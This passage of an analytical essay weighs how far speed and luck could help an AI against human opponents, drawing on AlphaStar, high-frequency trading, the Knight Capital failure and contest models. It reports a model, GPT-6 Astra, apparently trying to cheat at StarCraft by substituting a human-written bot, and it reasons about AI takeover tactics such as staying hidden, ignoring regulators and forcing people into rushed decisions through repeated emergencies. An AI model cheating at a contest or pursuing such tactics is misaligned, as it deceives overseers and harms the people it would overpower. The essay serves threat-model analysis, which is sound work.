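In a reply to Heninger's pinball post, the writer Gwern Branwen argued more broadly that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very quickly can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions, while a slow one needs to forecast well or intervene forcefully.

Branwen's examples come mostly from engineering. In an experimental fusion reactor, the hot gas is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds if left alone. The systems that hold it in place are very fast but not very sophisticated. A Japanese laboratory built a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors with a high-speed camera and a fast mechanical hand. The robot can see which shape its opponent's hand is forming and respond in time, so it doesn't need a theory of the opponent's psychology.

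The six-hour example shows why weak interventions can be enough. Suppose a controller brings a deviation back to one unit every time it acts. If it acts every hour, the deviation grows to 1.12 units between actions, and the controller has to remove 0.12. If it acts once a day, the deviation grows to 16 units and it has to remove 15, a correction more than a hundred times as large. The hourly controller's 24 corrections add up to only about three units a day.

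The substitution has limits. AI Impacts notes that to control a chaotic system, you need inputs of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. You also have to supply them faster than the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of e. For chaotic networks of neurons, that is typically under a second. Talking to a person is the wrong kind of input and too slow to steer their brain in this way, although ordinary persuasion may still work.

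Fast reactions also depend on seeing the opponent's move in time. If both players chose in secret and revealed their choices together, the robot could beat chance only by predicting its opponent. Similarly, an AI that reacts instantly to public announcements gains nothing against a government that keeps its plans secret until it acts.

A long delay between an action and its effect causes a different problem. Someone who finds a shower too cold and keeps turning up the heat before the warmer water arrives will end up scalded. A controller has to wait for the effects of what it has already done or predict them, and acting more often without doing either makes things worse. Many social and economic actions have similar delays. A central bank could change interest rates every minute, but it would still have to wait months to see most of the effect on prices.

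Speed also doesn't help much once nobody can revise the plan, because an AI that reacts within a microsecond may still have no way to affect the outcome.

### How slow steps limit a fast thinker

Most plans combine thinking with slower work such as building, shipping, running experiments and waiting for other people. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. The same reasoning applies to plans. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a plan's time and becomes k times faster, the whole plan becomes

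1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster.

Suppose a plan takes 100 days, 80 of them spent thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the plan takes 20.8 days and runs about 4.8 times faster. If only 20 of the 100 days are spent thinking, the same improvement cuts the plan to 80.2 days, making it about 1.25 times faster. Even instantaneous thinking would make the first plan only 5 times faster and the second about 1.25 times faster.

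The mRNA vaccine that Heninger's readers discussed is a more extreme case. Design took two days and the other work took a year, so instantaneous design would have shortened the project by about half a percent.

The law assumes that the plan otherwise stays the same, but a fast thinker can choose a plan with fewer slow steps. It might also run slow steps at the same time. Four laboratories could finish 80 days of experiments in 20 days if the work could be split into four equal sets and no set depended on the results of another. Better thinking might also make some experiments unnecessary. All of this takes resources or skill as well as speed, and some waiting is unavoidable. For example, nobody can learn in a week whether a treatment is still safe after five years.

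A small overall gain can also be enough to win a race. If an AI and its opponents each need 80 days of physical work, but the AI spends 20 fewer days thinking, it finishes 20 days ahead. How much that lead matters depends on whether the first to finish can stop the others.

Human defenders have slow steps too. Suppose a security team takes two hours to analyse a warning and another hour to get approval for a response. An AI tool that does the analysis in a minute cuts the cycle from 180 minutes to 61, with 60 of them spent waiting for approval. To respond much faster than that, the team would have to give up some human control over its own system.

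### AlphaStar

The computer game *StarCraft II* is a test of how much speed helps against skilled people. Two players gather resources, build bases and command armies without taking turns. They see enemy units only when their own are nearby, and they have to divide their attention between long-term plans and controlling individual soldiers. Players measure their speed in actions per minute.

In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. TLO was not playing the alien race he specialised in, but MaNa was among the ten strongest players of the race he played. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its reactions took 350 milliseconds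 on average.

The averages were misleading. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that keyboard shortcuts that rapidly repeat commands had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the players did during their fastest five-second periods. Early in the second game, MaNa reached 615 actions per minute by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved little. AlphaStar peaked at 495 during a battle, while moving and aiming units with precise timing.

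In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players mostly peaked at between 200 and 350 actions per minute in combat. He could not confirm any peak above 450. AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 or higher in each of its five wins against MaNa, without wasted or inaccurate clicks. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human player has to move a camera. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thought this was harder to establish than many critics claimed.

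MaNa won a later exhibition game against a version that had to use a camera, by exploiting a glaring error in how it managed its units. That version had trained for only half as long, so its defeat is weak evidence of how much the wider view helps.

DeepMind then restricted the program further. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that used a camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the game's public servers against people who had agreed to take part. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. TLO, a co-author who advised DeepMind, said its control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

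AlphaStar had not surpassed the best human players under these rules. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts it in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, so more than a hundred people could have ranked above it. It won 25 of its last 30 games with its best race and 18 of 30 with each of the others. The restricted program was still stronger than almost everyone, so speed cannot have been its only advantage. But the earlier and later versions differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much speed had contributed.

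A separate experiment varied the limit on actions while keeping the rest of the training the same. The ratings below come from games against other AI agents on one map, and higher is better.

| Maximum rate of actions, compared with the usual limit | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

A very slow agent played badly, but raising the action rate from half the usual limit to the full limit made almost no difference. Allowing more actions than that made the agent weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting the control of individual units instead of learning a wide range of strategies. If so, the result shows how speed affects learning, not that a trained player would benefit from acting more slowly, and the fast agents might have caught up with more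 training.

### Real-time games since AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues note that another program, OpenAI Five, defeated a professional team at *Dota 2*, a real-time game in which teams of five fight each other, and beat 99.4% of the people who played against it online. It played a version with simplified rules and fewer characters, and it did not have to view the game through a camera.

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human team at *League of Legends*, a similar game, in 2026. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), the AI would have to watch the screen through a camera and could not react or click faster than an average person. Most of the doubts about AlphaStar's first matches would not apply under these conditions, since the AI would have to win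 through decisions and teamwork.

General-purpose models often think for a long time before answering, which is a handicap in such games. The commercial forecaster that Scott Alexander tried took five minutes to produce a forecast, half the length of a typical *StarCraft II* game. A model can avoid this delay by building a faster program to play for it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra competed at *StarCraft* this way in October 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the model tried to swap in a bot written by people after its own had struggled in a three-way contest. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) describes the same episode as cheating. One contest is limited evidence, but it suggests that a model near the frontier in other subjects can still be mediocre at building a real-time player.

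### Attack and defence in computer networks

Conflict over computer networks involves fewer slow physical steps. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and at its busiest made thousands of requests, often several per second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its full extent, banning accounts as it found them.

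The seconds between requests and the ten days of investigation measure different things, so their ratio does not show how far ahead the attackers were. Most individual requests achieve little, and defenders can block an account long before they understand the whole campaign. The attackers also had slow steps, such as checking Claude's results, which sometimes included invented login details or public information presented as a secret discovery. If the 90% of the work that Claude did would have taken people 90% of the time, doing it a hundred times faster would have made the whole campaign about nine times faster.

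Defenders can most safely speed up their decisions where a mistaken response is easy to undo. Software that disconnects one office computer without waiting for approval may interrupt someone's work if the alarm is false. Disconnecting a hospital's entire network could put patients at risk, so a hospital has good reason to keep a person in charge of that decision, even though waiting for approval gives a fast attacker more time.

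## High-frequency trading

Stock markets are a cleaner test of the value of speed than games or computer networks, because an exchange records who acted first and what acting first was worth. If speed helps anywhere without long-range prediction, it should help in high-frequency trading, because share prices are very hard to predict far ahead and the trading firms mostly don't try. Their computers buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second, often in response to information their rivals can see too.

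### A race for an outdated price

Most exchanges keep an order book for each share, which lists every outstanding offer to buy or sell. A new buy order trades immediately if the book already contains an offer to sell at the order's price or lower. Otherwise it is added to the book. The exchange's computer handles messages about a share one at a time, in the order they arrive.

A market maker is a trader who keeps offers both to buy and to sell, called quotes, in the book. One might offer to buy at $100.00 and to sell at $100.01, and earn the one-cent difference (the spread) whenever other people trade at both prices. A quote stays in the book until someone trades against it or the market maker cancels it. It becomes stale when news changes what the share is worth before the market maker updates the price.

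Suppose a market maker in New York is offering to sell 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for $100.01 each. In Chicago, the price of a futures contract on the same index jumps, which makes each share of the fund worth about $100.05. The news takes about four milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to reach New York, even at the speed of light. Every fast firm that watches Chicago concludes that the shares on offer are now underpriced.

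Firm A's order to buy at $100.01 reaches the New York exchange first. The market maker's cancellation arrives ten microseconds (millionths of a second) later, and firm B's order five microseconds after that. Firm A buys all 1,000 shares for four cents less per share than they are now worth, gaining $40. The market maker learns that it was too late to cancel, and firm B's order expires.

Firm A knew nothing the others didn't know. It needed only the very safe forecast that New York prices would follow the jump in Chicago, and it had not forecast the jump itself. Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it.

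Being as fast as everyone else does not protect the market maker. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models these races with several equally fast firms that see the news at the same moment. If there are six firms and one owns the stale quote, that firm sends one cancellation while the other five send orders to buy. Which message the exchange handles first is random, so the market maker avoids the loss only one time in six. Market makers have to charge a wider spread to cover such losses, and other investors pay it.

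### Faster firms, same prize

Budish and colleagues studied the prices of this futures contract and the largest fund that tracks the index from 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over a minute or more, but in 2011 the correlation between their changes was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and less than 0.01 over one millisecond. This is expected, since no signal can travel from Chicago to New York in a millisecond. But each time one price moves before the other, traders can profit by being the first to react.

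Firms spent heavily to win these races. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a $300 million cable between the two cities. It followed a straighter route than earlier cables and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon became faster still. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011.

The median profit per opening stayed at about 0.08 index points for each unit traded throughout the period, although in most businesses this much competition would also have reduced the profit. The number of openings depended mainly on how much prices were moving. Budish and colleagues valued the openings in this one pair of assets at about $75 million a year.

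Pricing mistakes like those the Kalshi developer exploited disappear once enough people look for them. But every large price change creates a new chance to profit from being faster than other traders, and competition only raises the speed a firm needs to take it.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market records show only completed trades, so they include the winner of each race but not the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021) uses all 2.2 billion messages sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange on 43 days in autumn 2015, including those from failed attempts. It counts a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for any sender to have been reacting to another, typically within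 about 200 microseconds.

| Races in the average FTSE 100 share (the 100 largest British companies) | |
|---|---|
| Races per day | 537 |
| Average gap between the winner and the first loser | 79 microseconds |
| Most common gap | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Total time spent in races per day | 0.043 seconds |
| Share of trading volume | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |

If such messages arrived at random, two would fall within 200 microseconds of each other only about 1.4 times a day, so very few of these races can be coincidences.

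Six firms won 82% of the races, but most of the losers were also among these six. They are so evenly matched that luck decides many individual races. The most successful firm won 21% and was the first loser in another 18%, while the second won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's, because the exchange's own systems take slightly longer to pass on some messages than others.

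Slower firms rarely competed. They supplied 58% of the quotes that racers traded against, but tried to cancel them in fewer than 8% of races, compared with 35% for the top six firms. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a slower firm receives notice of the trade before it works out that its quote is stale, which in Boyd's terms means the fast firms are inside its decision cycle.

The winners did not need to predict prices far ahead. Aquilina and colleagues compared the price in each race with the market price at various times afterwards. The average profit on a FTSE 100 share was 0.08 ticks (a tick is the smallest permitted price change) after one millisecond, 0.39 after a second and 0.48 after ten seconds. It rose only to 0.51 after 100 seconds, so within ten seconds the price already reflected almost all the information that had set off the race.

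Even with forecasts this short, about one race in five showed a loss a second later, and after ten seconds the standard deviation of the profit was about nine times its average. A firm that wins thousands of races a day can still rely on the average, by the same square-root rule that applies to a gambler with many small bets.

The races act like a tax on investors of about half a basis point, or roughly £5 on a £100,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, though the figure ranges from 7% to 42% depending on how a race is defined. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. These global figures are rough because the researchers extrapolated them from nine weeks on one exchange.

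### Rank and profit

The London data show who wins races, but not whether winning them makes a firm more profitable overall than its rivals. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) uses records from the Swedish financial regulator that identify the traders in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. Sixteen high-frequency firms traded enough to be included.

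A firm's speed was measured by its reaction time, which is the gap between someone trading against one of the firm's waiting orders and the firm then trading in the same share with a new order of its own. The figure used for each firm was the reaction time that only one in a thousand of its reactions beat.

The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Over the same period, the average for the top five fell from more than 1,280 microseconds to nearly the leader's time. The average for all the firms stayed near 25 milliseconds, since many never tried to be the fastest.

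Revenue depended on a firm's rank in speed rather than its absolute reaction time. If every firm halves its reaction time, the same firms still win the races, but a firm that does so alone takes trading opportunities from the rest. The five fastest firms, and especially the fastest, earned much more than the others. A firm at the 90th percentile of revenue earned 61,354 kronor a day from these shares (about $8,000 at the time), nearly nine times the median firm's 6,990.

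Two of Baron and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that fast firms are simply better at everything, including analysis. The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded than slower ones, so their individual trades were no better, but they took more trading opportunities. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, the firms that moved up the speed ranking did better afterwards. Firms chose whether to buy the upgrade, so this was not a true experiment, but it is stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

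The advantage also lasted. New firms entered during the five years, but revenues remained as concentrated as before. The newcomers tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

### Virtu's one losing day

When the American firm Virtu Financial applied to sell shares to the public in 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days between 2009 and 2013. Critics took this as a sign that high-speed traders have an unfair advantage (Fortune, 2015).

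Virtu's later filings repeat the claim over more days. The April 2014 version of Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* adds 40 days and still reports a single losing day, in 2012, out of 1,278. Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 4* (2015) reports one in 1,485. A company selling shares wants to look reliable, but it also faces legal penalties for false statements in such filings.

The same filings show that little of this came from predicting prices correctly. In the first quarter of 2014, Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day, and 49.6% of them were not profitable. In all of 2014, it closed only 49% of its positions at a profit. It made 5.3 million trades a day that year and earned $435 million from trading after direct costs, or about 33 cents a trade.

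Virtu's consistency came from breadth and caution as well as speed. It traded more than 11,000 securities and other instruments in 34 countries. When it bought something, it tried to offset the risk almost immediately by selling something whose price moved the same way. It also kept its positions small and, by its own account, did not speculate on the direction of prices.

This approach kept Virtu's daily gains modest too. It made between $1 million and $2 million on 1,011 of the 1,278 days, and more than $5 million on only two. Its record is good evidence that a fast and broad competitor can win almost every day without foresight.

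### Slowing the market down

Budish and colleagues blame the race on the market's rules. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

In the example of the stale quote, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the next auction. A rival that is ten microseconds faster would benefit only if the news arrived in the last instant before the orders closed, which happens about once in 10,000 times:

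10 microseconds / 100,000 microseconds = 0.0001.

If the market maker still failed to cancel, firms A and B would bid in the same auction, and the higher bidder would get the shares. Their bids would push the price up towards $100.05, so most of the $40 would go to the seller. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues add that continuous markets implicitly rely on computers being infinitely fast, and that batching would probably make small, sudden crashes less common.

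Exchanges have mostly preferred speed bumps, which delay some or all orders by a fixed amount. Aquilina and colleagues list five proposals between 2015 and 2019, from stock, futures and metals exchanges. The best known came from IEX, an American stock exchange that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. IEX can update certain waiting orders without this delay, so their prices change before a fast trader can exploit them. In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rejected a speed bump proposed by the exchange Cboe EDGA, but in 2025 it approved an options exchange from IEX with a similar delay. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020.

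These rules can remove a speed advantage without making anyone else faster. A company that runs AI agents could do the same by holding their actions in a queue, checking them, and releasing them once an hour. As with an exchange, this works only if the agents have no other way to act.

### Where AI fits in

The largest trading firms are now far larger than Virtu was in 2014. Jane Street took in $20.5 billion from trading in 2024 and $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone. It also holds some positions for days or longer, so its revenue does not measure the value of speed alone. Virtu's own revenue rose from $723 million in 2014 to about $2.9 billion in 2024, partly because it bought two competitors.

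Large AI models are much too slow to take part in a latency race. Alexander's commercial forecaster took five minutes to produce one answer. In that time, the average FTSE 100 share would go through about five races, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. Even a model that answered in half a second would take thousands of times too long.

Trading firms therefore use AI for the slower parts of trading. They train machine-learning models in advance to estimate where prices will be in the next seconds, minutes or hours, and simpler programs then act on the estimates. XTX Markets, a London firm with more than 25,000 of the chips used to train AI, built its business on such forecasts without trying to have the fastest connections. Its success shows that firms can profit from better short-range prediction as well as from speed.

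An AI in conflict with people could likewise leave its fast reactions to a simpler program, as GPT-6 Astra did at *StarCraft*. But the program could respond well only to situations the AI had prepared for.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Speed also multiplies mistakes. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software to handle customers' orders. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new orders switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop once an order had been filled, but an earlier software change had disconnected the part that counted the shares filled.

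The server had 212 customer orders to fill. In 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and made about four million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $170,000 for each second of the error. At that rate, Knight lost about as much every nine seconds as Virtu typically made in a day.

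A person making the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have made 270 bad trades in that time. Knight's programs traded far faster than the people responsible for them could work out what was wrong. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with another high-frequency trading firm the following year.

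Virtu describes a safeguard against this kind of failure. If a trading strategy's revenue goes outside preset limits, the system freezes the strategy and alerts the managers. The freeze costs Virtu some profit when markets are unusually volatile, but it takes effect as fast as the strategy trades.

An AI that acted thousands of times faster than its opponents would need similar checks, because a wrong assumption could do a lot of damage before anything corrected it. It could build checks for actions that it can stop halfway, but they would not help with actions that are irreversible from the start. The first few seconds of an error like Knight's might also expose an AI that was trying to stay hidden.

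### From trading to takeover

High-frequency trading supports the usual reply to the objection from chaos: competitors who face the same limit on prediction can still be unequal. The trading firms all have the same information and can predict the market with any confidence only seconds ahead, yet a few of them reliably take money from the rest.

The importance of rank also hurts defenders who are only slightly behind. In a race with one prize, a firm that is always a millisecond late does no better than one that is always an hour late. People opposing an AI could therefore lose most such races even with tools that were nearly as fast. The London data weaken this conclusion a little, since the leading firms are so close that each of them often loses.

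High-frequency trading differs from a takeover in what the winner gets. The value of a race depends on how far the price has moved and how many shares are on offer at the old price, so a firm that is already first earns nothing more by getting faster. If the top London firm's wins were of average value, they brought in about £22,000 a day across all FTSE 100 shares. More capital would not help much either, because doubling a firm's money does not double the number of stale quotes it finds. A takeover would require either much larger prizes or a way to turn small gains into lasting power.

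High-frequency trading firms also limit their risk in a way that someone seeking lasting power cannot. Most of them end the day with almost no open positions, so a bad forecast can't hurt them for long. Someone who wants to control companies, territory or computing centres has to hold them for years while opponents respond. Speed can help in acquiring them, but it does not remove the uncertainty about whether they can be kept.

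Rules restrain the firms as well. Aquilina and colleagues could study the races only because a regulator had the legal power to demand every message. In July 2025 India's market regulator temporarily barred Jane Street from its markets and ordered it to hand over about $570 million, accusing it of manipulating a share index, which the firm denies. An AI attempting a takeover would have little reason to obey such orders. But the rules also protect what the faster firm gains. Firm A keeps its cheap shares because the exchange treats the first order as binding and makes the market maker deliver. Outside a market, nobody has to hand anything over just because an AI acted first, so the AI would need some other way to make its opponents accept the result.

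Rivals can match a firm's speed. In Sweden, the rest of the top five firms caught up with the leader within about four years. This kept any single firm from getting far ahead, but it did little to help newcomers.

No trading firm has turned its speed into control of the market, but this is weak evidence that speed can't give a firm such control. None is known to have tried, and each has near-equal rivals that could stop it, as would-be conquerors did in the past.

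The experience of slow investors is more informative. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, roughly 3,000 times as long as the average London race, so human investors have traded for years against opponents thousands of times faster. This costs them about half a basis point per trade. The loss is small because when a pension fund buys a share to keep for 20 years, the value of that decision hardly changes in a day. Fast traders can take a little from the fund when it trades, but they can't make it trade more often. An AI with a similar advantage would gain much more if it could force its opponents to make important decisions quickly, for example by creating one emergency after another.

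## How chance narrows the gap between unequal competitors

Luck decides many races between London's leading trading firms because the firms are almost equally fast. If a contest involves enough luck, even a clearly weaker competitor will often win. How often depends on how large the skill gap is compared with the luck, and on whether the luck affects both sides alike.

### Skill plus noise

In a simple model of a contest, each side's result is its skill plus a random amount, and the higher result wins. Skill means a side's average result, so it includes anything that raises that average, such as speed or resources. Suppose one side's skill is higher by d. The random amounts are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. They are private noise, because each affects only one side's result.

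The better side loses only if its opponent is luckier by more than d. The variances of the two random amounts add up to 2σ², so the difference in luck has a standard deviation of σ√2. The better side therefore wins with probability

Φ(d / (σ√2)).

Φ (the Greek letter phi) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Half the curve lies below the middle, so Φ(0) is 50%. Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) about 98%. For a skill gap of 1, the formula gives these results.

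| Private noise on each side (σ) | Better side wins |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.98% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 5 | 56% |

The skill gap is the same in all three cases, but the weaker side wins about 1 in 5,000 contests in the first and 44 in 100 in the last.

The better side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of d to σ. If σ is 5 and the skill gap grows from 1 to 10, that chance rises from 56% to 92%. Chance can therefore protect people from an AI that is modestly better than they are, but not from one whose lead keeps growing. The exception is a task with little room for improvement, where the gap can't grow much.

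### Common noise

Many random events affect both sides, and those that affect all competitors in the same way are called common noise. In a yacht race, nobody can predict the wind hours ahead, so finishing times are hard to forecast. But if all the boats sail in the same wind, a calm that delays one by an hour delays the others by about as much, and the best crew still tends to finish first.

In the model, common noise adds the same random amount C to both results. Only the difference between the results decides the contest, and C drops out of it:

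(skill A + C) − (skill B + C) = skill A − skill B.

Suppose the skill gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2 for the private noise and 100 for the common noise. Even the best possible forecast of either side's result would be off by about 80 units on average, but the better side would still win 99.98% of the time.

This makes the objection from chaos incomplete. An AI could beat its opponents almost every time even if nobody can predict the world. Unpredictable events make competitors more equal only if they help one side more than the other. A recession that neither side foresaw might cost each of them a tenth of its money, which would leave the ratio of their wealth unchanged.

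In practice, the two sides usually share only part of their luck. If each side's luck has a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between them is ρ, the difference in luck has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The table gives the better side's chances of winning when the skill gap is 1 and σ is 5.

| Correlation between the two sides' luck | Better side wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 67% |
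| 0.99 | 92% |
| 1 | 100% |

The second row gives the sceptic some support. When chance events are large enough, the small part of them that the two sides don't share can still be larger than the gap in skill.

Common noise also matters when a step has to meet a fixed standard, because nothing cancels it out. If an earthquake closes every factory in a region, an AI that runs the best one still can't build its machines.

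### When a shared shock decides the contest

A shock that hits both sides can decide a contest if they hold different positions. For example, if the market crashes, an investor holding cash comes out ahead of one holding shares, even if neither saw the crash coming and the one holding shares is the better investor.

To put this in the model, give each side an exposure b, the amount by which its result changes when the shock is one unit larger. The difference between the results now includes

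(b_A − b_B) × C,

which disappears only if the exposures are equal. Take the low-noise case again, with a skill gap of 1 and private noise of 0.2, and let C have a standard deviation of 10. If both exposures are 1, the better side wins 99.98% of the time. If they are 1 and 0.8, it wins 69% of the time, and if they are 1 and 0, only 54%.

An AI and its human opponents would probably be vulnerable to very different shocks. A long power cut would stop data centres, while people could carry on for a time without electricity. A pandemic would harm people but leave computers running, at least until they needed repair. Such shocks would act much like private noise. The two sides' vulnerabilities would differ less if the AI still relied on human workers, or if people had come to rely on AI for essential services, because a shock to either side would then hurt both.

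A competitor can also choose how much it is exposed to chance. Virtu offset its purchases with sales of similar assets, so a fall in the whole market hardly affected it. A yacht that is ahead can stay close to its nearest rival so that both sail in the same wind. Neither has to predict the market or the wind to do this. A competitor that is behind may want more exposure to chance.

### Tullock's contest function

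The bell-curve model takes the skill gap as given. Economists often want to know how a side's chances depend on what it puts into a contest, such as money spent on lawyers, weapons or advertising. They use contest functions, which turn each side's effort into a probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare these to production functions, which relate a factory's inputs to its output.

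The best-known contest function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. If the two sides commit resources x and y, the first wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r measures how strongly resources affect the outcome. At r = 0, the contest is a coin toss, however much each side commits. At r = 1, it is a raffle in which each unit of resources is one ticket. When r is very large, the side with more resources almost always wins.

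| r | Chance of winning with twice the resources | Chance with ten times the resources | Resources needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 99.999% | 1.55 times the opponent's |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 9 times |
| 0.2 | 53% | 61% | 59,049 times |

The last column comes from setting (x/y)^r equal to 9, since a 90% chance of winning means odds of nine to one. When chance dominates, no realistic lead in resources is large enough to give a competitor that 90% chance.

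Tullock's function is closely related to the skill-plus-noise model. Jia and colleagues describe four ways to derive it, one of which starts from noise. Suppose each side's skill is the natural logarithm of its resources, so every doubling of resources adds the same amount of skill. Each side's total is its skill plus private noise from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed, bell-shaped distribution. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/r, so a low r means a lot of it. The side with more resources then has the higher total with exactly the probability that Tullock's formula gives.

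The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that Tullock's formula makes success depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources, and that a second family of formulas, based on the difference, had been ignored. The choice matters when both sides are large. With r = 1, a side with 20 units against 10 wins 67% of the time, but a side with 1,010 against 1,000 wins only 50.2%. A formula based on the difference gives the same chance in both cases, because the lead is ten units in both. Under such a formula, a side that commits nothing can still win, whereas under Tullock's it always loses to an opponent that commits anything.

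At the start of a conflict with an AI, humans would hold most of the world's resources. Suppose the AI controlled a hundredth as much as its opponents. By Tullock's formula, its chance of winning would be one in ten billion at r = 5, about 1% at r = 1 and 28% at r = 0.2. Nobody has measured r for a struggle like this, and the answer also depends on how one counts resources, since an AI that acted faster or in more places might get more out of each unit. But the example shows that chance helps whichever side is weaker at the time, which may be the AI.

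### Noise and effort

Noise can also change how hard competitors try. In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed firms that run tournaments among their workers, for example by promoting whoever produces the most. They found that workers try less hard when luck affects the result more.

When two equally able workers compete and each one's result includes independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, a little extra effort changes who wins only if they would otherwise have almost tied. If the noise is normally distributed, one small unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by about 0.28/σ. If winning is worth V more than losing, that unit brings an average gain of 0.28V/σ, and the worker keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost more than that. Doubling the noise halves the gain. If the cost of effort e is e²/2, it also halves the effort, for example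 from 2.8 to 1.4 when V is 10 and σ rises from 1 to 2. The employer can restore the original effort by doubling the difference between the prizes.

In a struggle for control of the world, so much would be at stake that chance alone would hardly discourage either side from trying hard to win. Chance could matter more in the years before such a struggle. A company that thinks luck will mostly decide whether its AI systems cause a disaster has less reason to pay for better monitoring.

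### Libratus and Pluribus

Poker is a test of AI against people in a game with a lot of luck. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five shared ones. Players bet as the shared cards appear, and in the no-limit version they can stake everything they have at any point. A compulsory bet called the big blind sets the scale of the game. A single hand can swing by hundreds of big blinds, according to *PokerSkill* (2026), a paper on language models that play poker.

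In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against four leading professionals over 20 days. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports a margin of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a p-value of 0.0002. Libratus also beat each professional individually. The p-value calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right because the professionals kept looking for weaknesses and Libratus fixed some of its own overnight.

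These figures imply a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand, nearly a hundred times the average gain. If we assume the totals follow a bell curve, Libratus's chance of being ahead depends on the length of the match as follows.

| Hands played | Chance that Libratus is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 120,000 | 99.99% |

Someone who watched Libratus for an evening would have learned very little about whether it was better than its opponents.

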